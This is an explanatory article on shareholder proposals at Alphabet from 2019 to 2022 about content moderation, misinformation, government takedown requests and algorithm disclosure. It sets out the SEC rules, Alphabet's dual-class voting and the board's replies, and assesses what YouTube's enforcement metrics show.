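# Shareholder proposals on misinformation and content moderation at Alphabet, 2019–2022

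## How shareholder proposals work at Alphabet, and which ones concerned content

Alphabet Inc. owns Google, which owns YouTube. Between 2019 and 2022, some of Alphabet's investors used its annual shareholders' meeting to press the company on content governance, meaning the rules a platform sets for content and how it enforces them. They asked for reports on misinformation and on government requests to remove material, more disclosure about algorithms, and closer oversight by the board of directors. The board recommended voting against all of these proposals, and none passed.

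Shareholder proposals, which Alphabet calls "stockholder proposals," appear in its proxy statement, the document that a US company sends its shareholders before the annual meeting. Most shareholders don't attend the meeting and vote "by proxy," instructing someone else to cast their votes. The proxy statement lists the items on the ballot with the board's recommendation on each. Management submits some of these items, such as the election of directors, and investors submit the shareholder proposals. Alphabet prints each proposal in the words of its proponent, the investor or group that filed it, followed by an opposing statement with the board's reasons for a vote against.

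A proposal of this kind is a request, and the board may decline it even if shareholders approve it. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law puts directors in charge of running the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, lets companies exclude a proposal that is not a proper subject for shareholder action under state law, as Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) describes. A proposal that ordered the board to act could be excluded on this ground, so proponents write "shareholders request" and rely on the embarrassment that a large vote can cause.

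### Who may file, and what a company may leave out

The SEC's Rule 14a-8 lets investors put proposals in a company's proxy statement at the company's expense. A shareholder can also raise a proposal at the meeting without using the rule, but must then reach other voters without the company's help. In 2019, one shareholder gave notice of such a proposal on compliance with US sanctions. Alphabet's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2019) gave it one paragraph, which said that the executives holding the company's proxies intended to vote against it.

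To file a proposal under the rule for the 2019 to 2021 meetings, an investor needed to have held $2,000 worth of voting shares, or 1% of them, for a year. Alphabet's shares traded above $1,000 for most of that time, so two shares were enough. In September 2020 the SEC tightened the requirements for meetings from 2022 onwards. Investors now needed to have held $2,000 worth of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Existing small holders had a transitional exemption that covered the 2022 season.

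A proposal and its supporting argument may total up to 500 words and must reach the company's corporate secretary months before the meeting. Azzad Asset Management, for instance, emailed its letter *Shareholder proposal for 2019 annual meeting* (2018) to Alphabet on December 17, 2018. In it, the firm objected to Google's reported plans to re-enter the search market in China, and an item on that subject was on the ballot the following June. The proponent or a representative must then present the proposal at the meeting, or the company need not put it to a vote.

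A company can keep a proposal off the ballot only on a ground listed in the rule. The most important ground for content proposals is "ordinary business", which lets a company leave out a proposal about its day-to-day operations, on the view that shareholders are badly placed to manage these from an annual meeting. Decisions about which videos to remove or how to rank search results look very much like ordinary business. However, the SEC has long recognised an exception for proposals that raise a significant question of social policy and do not try to micromanage the company. A request for a report on misinformation therefore depends on that exception.

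The scope of the exception depended on the SEC's staff, who for decades told companies informally whether they could safely exclude a given proposal. Under guidance from 2017 to 2019, the staff considered whether a policy issue was significant for the particular company. In November 2021, in Staff Legal Bulletin 14L, they replaced that test with whether the issue had a broad impact on society. They also took a narrower view of micromanagement. As a result, more social-policy proposals avoided exclusion.

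The change came in time for Alphabet's 2022 ballot, which had seventeen shareholder proposals, up from eight the year before. The bulletin is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the 2019 ballot had thirteen proposals under the older, stricter reading.

Proponents may try again after losing a vote, but a company may leave out a proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one if the latest vote was within the past three years and support fell below a set level. The SEC measures support as a share of votes for and against, ignoring abstentions. The 2020 amendments raised the required levels, and this change also applied to meetings from 2022.

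| Times voted on in the past five years | Support needed before the amendments | Support needed after them |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3% | 5% |
| Twice | 6% | 15% |
| Three times or more | 10% | 25% |

Much of this process may soon end. SEC staff withdrew the 2021 bulletin in February 2025. They stopped answering most exclusion requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed abolishing the rule itself.

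### Three classes of share, and what it takes to pass

Getting a proposal on the ballot at Alphabet is much easier than getting it passed. The company has three classes of shares. Class A shares trade publicly and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and insiders own almost all of them. Class C shares trade publicly but carry no vote, so an investor who owns only Class C can neither vote on a proposal nor file one.

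Alphabet reported 299.4 million Class A shares and 46.5 million Class B shares in April 2019. With one vote per Class A share and ten per Class B share, there were about 765 million votes, and Class B had 61% of them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 39.2 million Class B shares. That was about 11% of the voting shares but 51.2% of the votes (26.1% for Page and 25.2% for Brin, in the company's rounded figures). Alphabet's directors and executive officers, including the founders, had 58% of the votes.

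Alphabet's founders kept their voting majority after they stepped down as executives in December 2019, and both stayed on the board. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2022 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2022), the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, which wanted one vote per share, still put their control at over 51%. The board defended the structure as a source of stability that protects the company from short-term pressure. Proposals for equal voting appeared on every Alphabet ballot from 2018 to 2022.

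To pass, a shareholder proposal needs votes from a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, in person or by proxy, and entitled to vote on it. Class A and Class B shares count together. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the abstaining shares still count as voting power present. Broker non-votes, which occur when a broker holds shares for a client who has sent no instructions, do not count either way. If a shareholder returns a signed proxy card but leaves an item blank, the company votes those shares as the board recommends.

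Outside shareholders cannot pass a proposal that Page and Brin oppose, as the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog pointed out after the 2017 meeting. If every Class A share had backed a proposal in 2019 and every Class B share had opposed it, the proposal would have failed with 39% of the vote. If everyone except the two founders had backed it, it would have failed with just under 49%. Outside shareholders also cannot vote out directors who ignore them, which is the usual remedy, because the founders' votes carry the same weight in those elections.

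The share structure also makes the SEC's thresholds for refiling a proposal harder to meet, because they apply to all votes cast, including the founders'. If the founders vote against a proposal and all other shareholders vote, the proposal needs about 10% of the others' votes to reach the 5% threshold, about 31% to reach 15%, and slightly more than half to reach 25%.

### The forerunner of 2018

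The 2019 content governance proposal followed two earlier ones. Item 12 in Alphabet's *2017 Proxy Statement* (2017), a request for a report on "fake news", failed. The next year Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that specialises in sustainable investing, returned with a broader proposal, item 10 in Alphabet's *Notice of 2018 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2018). It asked for a report on how well Google enforced the content policies in its terms of service, and on the risks that content controversies, including election interference, posed to the company's finances, operations and reputation.

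Arjuna's argument was largely financial. The firm cited reports that Russian agents had bought Google ads to interfere in the 2016 US election, the prospect of regulation in several countries, and a Nomura Securities estimate that YouTube had lost up to $750 million in revenue because advertisers feared their ads would appear beside objectionable videos. It argued that, under its policies, Google reacted to problems after they occurred.

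Alphabet named two co-filers, Bruce Alexander Gaguine and the New York State Common Retirement Fund, a large public pension fund. Arjuna Capital's *Alphabet Meeting* (2018), a press release from the day of the vote, instead lists the New York fund, Harrington Investments and Baldwin Brothers. According to the release, Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, recommended supporting the proposal.

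The board replied, as it would many times in later years, by pointing to what Google was already doing. Google was raising the number of people working on content enforcement to more than 10,000, had published its findings on the misuse of its products in the 2016 election, and would release a report that spring on how YouTube enforced its Community Guidelines. The first edition of the YouTube report came out in April 2018, before the vote, and gave the public new information. But a report on enforcement actions was narrower than what Arjuna had requested, which included an assessment of whether enforcement worked and what failure might cost the company.

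Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2018) reports 84.5 million votes for the proposal, 577.3 million against and 3.7 million abstentions. (It misnumbers the proposal as item 12.) Support was 12.8% by the SEC's method and 12.7% by Alphabet's, which includes abstentions. The proposal had the third-highest support of the seven shareholder proposals that year, behind equal voting (28.9% by the SEC's method) and a report on the gender pay gap (15.7%).

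Under the rules then in force, a 12.8% vote was enough for the proposal to be resubmitted, and Proxy Preview, a guide to each season's shareholder proposals, describes the 2019 request as a resubmission. The later thresholds might have blocked it. They require at least 5% support if shareholders have voted on a subject once and 15% if they have voted on it twice, and a company could have argued that "fake news" in 2017 and content governance in 2018 were substantially the same subject.

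### The ballots of 2019 to 2022

Alphabet's shareholders considered 48 shareholder proposals over the four meetings, and the board opposed all of them. Twelve relate to content governance, either directly or through the board's oversight of human rights and social harm. The list draws on the 2019 and 2022 proxy statements already named, Alphabet's *Notice of 2020 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2020) and its *2021 Proxy Statement* (2021).

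| Year | Item | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | Board committee on societal risk |
| 2019 | 14 | Google Search in China |
| 2019 | 16 | Report on content governance |
| 2020 | 7 | Board committee on human rights risk |
| 2020 | 10 | Report on takedown requests |
| 2020 | 13 | Human rights or civil rights expert on the board |
| 2021 | 5 | Human rights or civil rights expert on the board |
| 2021 | 7 | Report on takedown requests |
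| 2022 | 12 | Report on government takedown requests |
| 2022 | 15 | Algorithm disclosures |
| 2022 | 16 | Misinformation and disinformation |
| 2022 | 17 | Report on the external costs of disinformation |

Deciding which proposals concerned content is partly a matter of judgment. A proposed committee on societal risk could have considered content among many other subjects. The table omits two 2022 proposals, on the siting of data centres and the privacy of user data, because they concern where Google keeps information and how it protects it rather than what people publish or find.

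The proponents' aims also differed. The National Legal and Policy Center, which filed item 12 in 2022, feared that Alphabet was removing lawful speech at the request of the US government. The investors behind item 16 on the same ballot, including the asset managers NEI Investments and Robeco, were concerned about misinformation.

Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 ballot had an item asking for a report on misinformation. Those meetings took place in June 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and in June 2021, about seven months after a bitterly disputed presidential election, when false claims about both were a constant public concern. Investors may still have been interested in the issue, because a ballot does not include proposals that proponents withdraw after talks with the company or that the company excludes under Rule 14a-8.

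## What the investors asked for and why

The twelve proposals that concerned content variously asked Alphabet to assess how well it enforced its rules, publish data about its algorithms, change how its board worked, or disclose what it removed for governments. The filers are only partly on record. Alphabet printed the 2019, 2020 and 2021 proposals without the filers' names, which the SEC's rule allows if a company supplies the names on request. In 2022 it named the lead filers but usually not the investors who joined them.

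### Reports on enforcement and risk

In 2019, investors renewed Arjuna Capital's 2018 request in Item 16, asking for a report on how well Google enforced its content policies and what risks controversies over content posed to the company. They cited controversies over election interference, freedom of expression and the spread of hate speech. They also recommended that the report cover the scale of abuse on Google's platforms and the ethical concerns it raised.

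The request to review effectiveness was the more demanding part, because a company can count the videos it removes without knowing how many it missed, how many people saw the videos before they came down, or how many removals were mistakes. A serious review would have to address all three, but the investors set no measure and left the method to Alphabet.

They listed freedom of expression beside hate speech because they saw Google both restricting legitimate content and leaving harmful content up. In October 2017, Google's automated system wrongly flagged files in Google Docs as breaking its rules and blocked them. In June 2018, YouTube apologised for repeatedly filtering videos by LGBTQ creators or cutting off their advertising income. That same month, news outlets reported that white supremacist content had become established on Google Plus, the company's social network, in breach of its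 policy. The research institute Data & Society found that YouTube left racist, misogynist and harassing videos online, and often earned money from them, as long as they contained no explicit slurs. If all this was right, Google was judging content inaccurately, and making its rules stricter or looser would not be enough to fix that.

The most serious evidence concerned the October 2018 attack on a Pittsburgh synagogue, in which a gunman killed eleven people. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks the spread of hate speech, found that the man charged with the shooting had linked to racist and antisemitic YouTube videos 71 times. These links show that YouTube hosted material he wanted to share, but not how he came across the videos, whether they influenced him, or whether they broke YouTube's rules. A review of enforcement could at least have answered the last question.

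A December 2018 Washington Post report supported the request more directly, finding that YouTube still hosted and even recommended hateful conspiracy videos a year after its chief executive had promised to curb such material. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also told Congress that there was more work to do on misinformation, and the European Union was pressing Google to act before its parliamentary elections in May 2019. The investors concluded that Google's failure to address these problems early created regulatory, legal and reputational risks.

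The next request for a report on misinformation came in 2022. Alphabet recorded three lead filers for item 16 on that year's ballot: NEI Investments, Robeco, and the Sustainability Group of Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge, a Boston investment adviser acting for the W. Andrew Mims Trust. They asked the board's audit and compliance committee to commission a human rights impact assessment, a structured study of how a product or policy affects people's rights. An independent third party would examine Alphabet's policies on misinformation (false information) and disinformation (false information that people spread deliberately), and Alphabet would publish a summary.

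The assessor would consider whether existing policies effectively limited the spread of false information, how directors and senior managers took human rights into account, and what the company could do better. In 2019, investors had sought a report on risks to the company, which Alphabet could have written itself. The 2022 request called for an outside assessor and was mainly concerned with harm to people.

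The investors took their standard from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Google had committed to uphold. Under these principles, a company should assess its actual and potential effects on human rights, act on what it finds, track the results and tell the public how it is addressing the harm. The investors acknowledged that Google had disclosed some of its work against misinformation. Google also took part in assessments by the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups work on free expression and privacy. But the investors argued that these efforts fell short of the UN standard.

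Google had also commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its Celebrity Recognition tool, which the investors dismissed as narrow. The assessment helps their case because it covered a single product, whereas Google's policies on false information affect anyone who uses Search or YouTube. It also helps because Google published a summary, showing that it could already do the kind of work the investors wanted.

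Read literally, the 2022 request also covered harm that Google's policies against misinformation might cause. An assessor who followed the wording would have to examine wrongful removals as well as falsehoods that stayed up, although the investors' supporting argument focused on the falsehoods.

John Chevedden, an individual investor who files proposals at many companies, made a broader economic argument in item 17 on the same ballot, which concerned the external costs of disinformation. He asked the board to commission a report on the risks of Alphabet putting its own returns ahead of healthy social and environmental systems, and on how those risks threaten shareholders with diversified portfolios.

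Chevedden reasoned that most shareholders own small stakes in many companies, so their wealth depends more on the whole economy than on any one firm. Disinformation can damage institutions and make it harder for societies to deal with serious threats. If Google earns money from disinformation, Alphabet's shareholders may gain a little on their Alphabet shares and lose more on everything else they own. An ordinary assessment of risks to the company would miss this loss, because other companies bear it.

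Chevedden cited a report that the ten most prolific publishers of climate disinformation had generated up to $5.3 million in Google Ads revenue in six months. At that rate, a full year would bring in less than a hundredth of one percent of Google's 2020 advertising revenue, which was more than $145 billion. The small sum fits his argument, since a practice can add little to Alphabet's revenue and still do harm elsewhere. He did not estimate that harm, and asked only for an analysis of where such costs might arise, without precise figures. It is plausible that misleading articles weaken public action and that this lowers economic output, but both effects are hard to measure.

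### Algorithms

A platform's ranking and recommendation systems also shape what people see. Algorithmic amplification is the additional spread content gains when these systems show it to more people. The Washington Post found that YouTube recommended conspiracy videos, an amplification problem that better removal would have only partly addressed.

Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund led the only proposal devoted to algorithms, item 15 in 2022. Trillium and its co-filers asked Alphabet to disclose more quantitative and qualitative information about its algorithmic systems. They suggested covering how Alphabet used algorithms to target and deliver advertisements, the systems' error rates, and their effects on users' speech and experiences. Management would decide exactly what to publish, and could use transparency standards that the Mozilla Foundation and researchers at New York University had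 proposed.

One of Trillium's examples shows why error rates might matter. In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that Google Ads blocked advertisers from using 83.9% of social and racial justice terms to choose where on YouTube to place their ads. A company might set up such a filter to keep ads away from hateful videos, but it could also cut off income from people who make videos against racism. Data on errors would show how often that happened. Black creators had sued YouTube and Alphabet in 2020, alleging racial discrimination.

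Trillium also cited new and proposed laws. Legislators in at least 17 US states had introduced general bills or resolutions on artificial intelligence in 2021, and four states had enacted them. Members of Congress had proposed disclosure rules for recommendation systems and targeted advertising. The European Union's proposed Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, would require platforms to keep searchable records of their ads and submit to audits. The implication was that Alphabet would soon have to disclose much of this information anyway.

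Most of Trillium's evidence concerned discrimination. The figure most relevant to amplification comes from item 13 in 2020, a proposal about the board. In the text Alphabet printed, the filers wrote that YouTube's recommendation algorithm drove approximately 70% of viewing on a service with nearly two billion monthly users. Investors repeated the figure in item 5 in 2021, printed in Alphabet's *Notice of 2021 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2021).

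Neither proposal gave a source for the 70% figure. It most likely came from Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, who said at the CES trade show in January 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of the time people spent watching. Alphabet would find it awkward to dispute a figure from one of its own executives. But it was a remark on a conference panel, already two years old when investors used it, and it covered all viewing, including music and cookery lessons. It shows how much influence the recommendation system has. If the system favoured false or extreme videos even slightly, those videos would reach an enormous audience, but the figure doesn't show whether it does.

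Investors saw YouTube's commercial goals as a possible reason for its failure to act on internal warnings. Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2019), a public letter asking other shareholders to support a proposal, drew on a Bloomberg investigation based on conversations with more than twenty current and former YouTube employees. Bloomberg reported that YouTube had spent years pursuing "engagement", a measure of views, viewing time and interactions, above its other business goals, and that its leaders were unable or unwilling to act on the warnings for fear of reducing engagement.

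The strongest form of the investors' case on amplification was that a system built to maximise engagement will promote false and extreme videos if they hold people's attention, even if no one intends it to. This case rested on interviews, and testing it would have taken data that only YouTube had. Trillium's request emphasised advertising, so even it would have produced that data only if management chose to include video recommendations.

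### Board oversight

Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge was mainly concerned with whether Alphabet's directors knew about such problems. In the same letter, the firm wrote that it was unclear whether the problems had reached the board, or even upper management, before they became a crisis. Item 6, which the firm filed in 2019, asked for a societal risk oversight committee of independent directors with relevant experience. The committee would continually review the effects of Alphabet's products on society, beyond what the law required, and could take advice from an outside panel of ethicists, technologists and civil liberties experts.

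False information was one concern among several, along with privacy, military work and self-driving cars, but the firm gave a concrete financial reason to worry about content. Alphabet earned over 85% of its revenue from advertising, and in February 2019 AT&T, Kellogg, Nestlé and Disney paused their advertising on YouTube over fears that people were using the site to form networks to exploit children. The episode shows that failing to control content can drive advertisers away, but it is little evidence of whether misinformation would have the same effect.

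The firm also argued that Google's existing oversight was too weak. Google had announced an outside council on the ethics of advanced technology in March 2019 and disbanded it less than two weeks later, after a controversy over its members. Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge took this as a sign that the board should be responsible for oversight. It stressed that it took no position on any particular ethical question, which made it easier for shareholders to support the proposal even if they disagreed about what Google should remove.

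In 2020, investors asked for a similar committee on human rights. In item 7, as Alphabet printed it, they listed risks including algorithms that, by selecting content for each user, could spread disinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. They called the existing oversight a patchwork. The audit committee dealt with data privacy and the board monitored "societal impact" in general, but the investors thought this left gaps.

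In item 13 in 2020 and item 5 in 2021, investors asked the board to nominate at least one independent candidate with widely recognised expertise in human or civil rights. The 2020 filers called Alphabet's content governance "ad hoc, ineffectual". They cited a finding by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, that a significant number of YouTube channels still spread antisemitic and white supremacist material after the company's crackdown on hate speech in June 2019. They also cited a 2019 Amnesty International report warning that Google's algorithms could lead it to promote or amplify abusive and hateful content.

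Some of the filers' other evidence was weaker. In both years they described the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, as "broadcast on YouTube". The attacker streamed it live on Facebook, and copies then spread to YouTube. The 2021 filers added that research from 2020 had found YouTube steering viewers towards increasingly extreme videos, but did not identify the research.

The argument for adding a committee or director was that directors with the right duties and knowledge could keep asking questions, while a report would cover only one moment. The addition would not in itself have given shareholders any information about misinformation. The investors got part of what they wanted in 2020, when Alphabet added civil and human rights to the audit committee's formal duties. Robeco, NEI, and Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge relied on that change in 2022, when they addressed their request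 for an assessment to the same committee.

### Removals at governments' request

Most of the proposals described so far came from investors who thought Google did too little about harmful content, but the investors behind the takedown proposals feared that it removed too much, at least when a government asked.

Item 10 in 2020 and item 7 in 2021 were almost identical. In the version Alphabet printed in 2020, the investors asked for a report on whether the company could publish a yearly list, by country, of the search terms and websites it had delisted, censored, downgraded or otherwise penalised in response to government requests. The word "downgraded" extended the request well beyond removals. Few people will find a site that Google moves to the tenth page of results, but a count of removals would not include it.

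The investors' main example was Russia. BuzzFeed, using Google's statistics, reported that the Russian government had made 175 requests to remove banned sites from search results, covering more than 160,000 web addresses, and that about 80% of the requests had led to removal. The writers' organisation PEN America wanted to know which sites Google had removed and by what criteria. The totals didn't show this, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had removed criminal material or political criticism. The investors therefore suggested that Google publish the substance of each request, its decision and the criteria it used, and notify customers whose content was affected.

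They also quoted the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, which had told Russia's Constitutional Court that the law forbade search engines from disclosing anything about an applicant's request. The investors may have asked for a feasibility study instead of the list itself because publishing the list could be illegal in some countries. Reports suggested that India might soon require companies to use technology to suppress content proactively, in which case Google might have no individual requests to disclose.

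The same fear of state censorship motivated the China proposal, item 14 in 2019. Investors asked for an assessment of how a Google search engine codenamed Dragonfly would affect human rights, after reports that Google was developing it and that it would block sites and search terms about human rights, democracy and religion.

These investors and those worried about misinformation both appealed to human rights standards. The takedown proposals cited a United Nations expert on freedom of expression, who had argued in 2018 that platforms should base what they allow on human rights law rather than on the varying laws of states or companies' private interests. Both groups also wanted outsiders to be able to see and judge how Google made its decisions.

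The investors' aims conflict when a government asks Google to remove a claim because it is false. An investor concerned about misinformation could see the removal as proper enforcement, while the National Legal and Policy Center, which filed the 2022 proposal about requests from the US government, could see it as censorship of lawful speech.

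## The board's answer, and how far existing reports met the requests

The board gave much the same answer to these proposals throughout the four years. It argued that Google was already fighting harmful content and publishing the results, and that the company had good commercial reasons to continue because its business depended on trust. When investors asked for a new board committee, the directors replied that existing committees covered the subject.

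### The case for voting against

The board gave its most detailed reply in 2019, in a nearly two-page response to the request for a report on content governance. It argued that people use Google because they expect reliable information, so the company has a "natural, long-term incentive" to keep disinformation off its products. The advertisers who left YouTube that February lend this argument some support, since they showed that harmful content can cost Google money. But the incentive doesn't guarantee that the company will succeed, and it is weaker for false videos that viewers enjoy and advertisers never notice.

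Most of the reply described enforcement. Automated systems flagged videos that might be extremist, and human reviewers decided whether the videos broke the rules. The removed videos then helped to train the systems, and Google's staff had reviewed over two million videos by hand to provide training examples. The board conceded that the systems still made mistakes. In the last quarter of 2018, YouTube removed 49,618 videos for violent extremism, and it removed 76.9 million videos by suspending the channels that posted them. Of the videos uploaded in September 2018 and removed for violent extremism, "well over 90%" had fewer than 10 views.

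For Search, the board pointed to more than 200,000 experiments in 2017, which led to about 2,400 changes. Outside raters helped judge the results using guidelines that Google published. In 2018, Google removed ads from about 1.2 million web pages that broke its rules on misrepresentative, hateful or other low-quality content. Those rules dealt with deceptive behaviour and did not cover whether political statements were true, so the advertising figures show little about false political claims.

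The board's answer was better supported on election advertising. Google verified the identity of people who bought ads for US federal elections, and it had opened a searchable library of the ads where anyone could look up the largest buyers and how much they had spent. An investor worried about a repeat of 2016 could therefore check part of Google's response themselves.

In 2019, the board responded to the proposal for a new committee by saying that the full board oversaw risk and that the Audit Committee had already discussed content quality and election interference. It said a new committee would be "a duplication of efforts with no incremental benefit". Alphabet used the same phrase in 2020 to oppose the proposed human rights committee, and added that YouTube had consulted dozens of experts before tightening its hate speech policy in 2019.

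The board also declined to reserve a place among its nominees for a human or civil rights expert, preferring to weigh each candidate's qualities together. In 2021 Alphabet stressed the expertise of its staff, who ran a Human Rights Program that advised product teams, and announced a council of executives to oversee them. Its reply named no director with recognised expertise in human or civil rights.

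In 2022 the board added the argument that giving Trillium the further detail it had requested about algorithms could expose trade secrets and help people manipulate Alphabet's systems. This is a serious objection, because spammers study search rankings closely and would use anything they learned. But it applies much less to error rates, which Trillium had suggested disclosing, because a company can publish how often a system makes mistakes without explaining how the system works.

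### What Google already published

The board relied heavily on *How Google Fights Disinformation*, a white paper that Google released in February 2019. In it, Google described three strategies: ranking good sources higher, countering people who try to deceive its systems, and giving users more context about what they see. It explained how it applied these in Search, News, YouTube and advertising. The paper is Google's own account of its methods and does not test how well they worked.

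YouTube's quarterly enforcement report contained more data. At first it gave counts of removed videos. By 2020, as Alphabet told shareholders, YouTube had added channel and comment removals, the rule that each video or channel had broken, and figures on appeals. The appeals data partly answered investors who feared wrongful removals, but they could show only the mistakes that creators contested, not the harmful videos that YouTube had missed.

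Google had also published figures on government removal requests since 2010, sorted by country, product, stated reason and branch of government. It shared requests with Lumen, a Harvard project that collects and posts them, and linked to Lumen from search results where the law allowed.

The table compares the main requests with the material that the board cited in reply.

| Request | What the board cited | What was still missing |
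|---|---|---|
| Report on enforcement and business risk (2019) | White paper, enforcement report, advertising reports | A test of effectiveness and an estimate of the risk to the company |
| Committee on societal or human rights risk (2019, 2020) | Oversight by the full board and the Audit Committee | A committee devoted to the subject |
| Feasibility of listing sites and terms restricted for governments (2020, 2021) | Government request figures, Lumen | An answer on feasibility, and any account of downgraded sites |
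| Human or civil rights expert on the board (2020, 2021) | Directors' general experience, expert staff | A director recognised for that expertise |
| More information on algorithms (2022) | Guides to Search, YouTube's rules, advertising policies | Error rates and effects on users' speech |
| Independent assessment of misinformation policies (2022) | Global Network Initiative assessment, YouTube's policies, removal figures | An outside assessment of those policies |
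| Report on the external costs of disinformation (2022) | White paper, advertising figures, removal figures | Any analysis of costs to the wider economy |

Google came closest to meeting the investors' request about takedowns. A researcher could use the figures on government demands to see which countries made the most, then look for individual demands in Lumen. But the investors had also asked about sites that Google pushed down the rankings, and neither source covered those. The board did not say whether a fuller list was impractical or, in some countries, illegal. Alphabet's 2021 reply repeated its 2020 reply almost word for word.

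The board's reply to John Chevedden fell furthest short of addressing the proposal. He had argued that disinformation could hurt shareholders through their other investments. The board described Google's efforts against disinformation and repeated that the company had an incentive to fight it, but did not discuss other companies or the wider economy. The incentive it cited was Alphabet's own long-term profits, which did not address his concern about losses elsewhere.

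### What removal counts can and cannot measure

A count of removals measures how much content a company took down, which may bear little relation to how much harmful content remains. If YouTube removes twice as many videos as it did a year earlier, it may have become better at finding them, people may have uploaded twice as many, or YouTube may have made its rules stricter. The board recognised part of this problem in 2020, when it warned that the figures could change as YouTube tightened its policies.

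YouTube removed 76.9 million videos through channel suspensions in the last quarter of 2018 and, according to Alphabet, 77.3 million in the last quarter of 2021. These nearly identical totals don't show whether YouTube had become safer or more dangerous. They also have little to do with misinformation. YouTube reported that nearly 80% of the channels it removed in the third quarter of 2018 had broken its rules on spam.

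The figure on views before removal is more informative, because a video that nobody watches does little harm. But it covers only videos that YouTube caught, and it counts videos rather than views. Suppose YouTube removes 1,000 videos, of which 950 had five views each and 50 had 100,000 each. Then 95% had fewer than 10 views, but the other 5% account for almost all of the roughly five million views. The board did not say how many views the rest of the removed videos had received.

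In April 2021 YouTube began publishing a better measure, the violative view rate, which is the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube samples views and sends the videos to its reviewers. The share they judge to break the rules gives an estimate for the whole site, which YouTube publishes as a range to allow for sampling error. For the last quarter of 2020 the range was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. YouTube said this was more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017.

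Unlike the removal counts, this method can count videos that YouTube's systems missed, and it gives popular videos more weight than obscure ones. The fall since 2017 therefore supports the board's view that enforcement was improving.

Even at a rate of 0.16% to 0.18%, every billion views would include 1.6 to 1.8 million views of videos that broke the rules. The published rate also combines every kind of violation except spam, so an investor cannot separate misinformation from, say, nudity. A worldwide average can hide much higher rates in particular countries or languages. Most importantly, the rate covers only videos that break YouTube's own rules, so it excludes false videos that the rules allow, however many people watch them.

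Even with these limits, the rate came closer to what investors had sought in 2019 than any figure the board had given them. Yet the board did not mention the rate in its 2022 replies on algorithms, misinformation and the costs of disinformation.

### Amplification and independent evidence

The violative view rate does not separate videos that YouTube recommended from those that people searched for, so it can't measure algorithmic amplification. YouTube had published some figures elsewhere on its recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. In December 2019 it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to, after changes that began that January. In 2021 it added that recommendations of borderline content produced well under 1% of viewing.

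If accurate, these figures suggest that YouTube had reduced the problem considerably. But YouTube decided which videos were borderline and did not release the data outsiders needed to check the result. The board did not use these figures in its 2022 replies. It listed "Reduce" among YouTube's "4 Rs", its policy of removing, reducing, raising and rewarding different kinds of content, but did not say how large the reduction had been.

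Alphabet told shareholders that "multiple academic and journalistic studies" had found its services to be of high quality and free of political or other improper bias. It named none of them, so shareholders could not judge the methods. Some research did favour YouTube. Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, for example, concluded in a study released in 2019 that YouTube's recommendations steered viewers away from extreme channels, although they studied recommendations to users who were not logged in. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation reported that recommendations had led its volunteers to 71% of the videos they regretted watching. The volunteers chose which videos to report, so the figure cannot be generalised to all YouTube users.

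A lack of political bias would not have shown that a recommendation system was not promoting falsehoods. The system could promote falsehoods that appeal equally to the left and the right, and a test for bias would not detect the problem.

The board's main independent source on human rights was the Global Network Initiative's 2020 assessment, which found that Google was making good-faith efforts to follow the group's principles. Unlike Google's own reports, it relied on an outside assessor. But the principles concern freedom of expression and privacy, especially when governments make demands of companies, so a company could follow them and still recommend a great deal of misinformation.

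In 2020 Alphabet said the outside human rights assessment of the Celebrity Recognition tool had "played an essential role" in shaping the tool's capabilities and the policies for its use. This is hard to reconcile with the board's position in 2022 that a similar study of misinformation would add little.

### The Audit Committee's wider remit

When the board added civil and human rights to the Audit Committee's charter in 2020, it also renamed the body the Audit and Compliance Committee. Alphabet did not give the month, but the April 2020 proxy statement still used the old name, so the change probably came later that year.

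Investors may have had some influence, since the proposal for a human rights committee was on the ballot that June. But Alphabet did not credit the proposal, and other explanations are at least as plausible. The same amendment strengthened oversight of competition and sustainability, and the US Department of Justice sued Google over competition in October 2020, so the directors may have been responding to several pressures at once.

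The amendment complicates the board's argument about duplication. In April 2020 the directors had said that the existing structure already allowed them to assess human rights risks. The new charter either put existing practice in writing or gave the committee new work, in which case the investors had been right about a gap. It made a named group of directors responsible but did not require the committee to publish anything.

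### Evidence since 2022

The EU's Digital Services Act has since required Google to produce assessments close to those investors had sought. Under the act, very large platforms and search engines must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, take steps to reduce them, and undergo an independent audit. The European Commission placed YouTube and Google Search under these rules in April 2023, according to Google's response to its second audit.

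Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers its services in a single public document and is much broader than the 2019 white paper, but it is still the company's own account. Google added risks from people's use of AI when thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots in the 2026 edition, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Scott and Jahangir caution that the risk assessments and audits do not address whether companies keep users safe.

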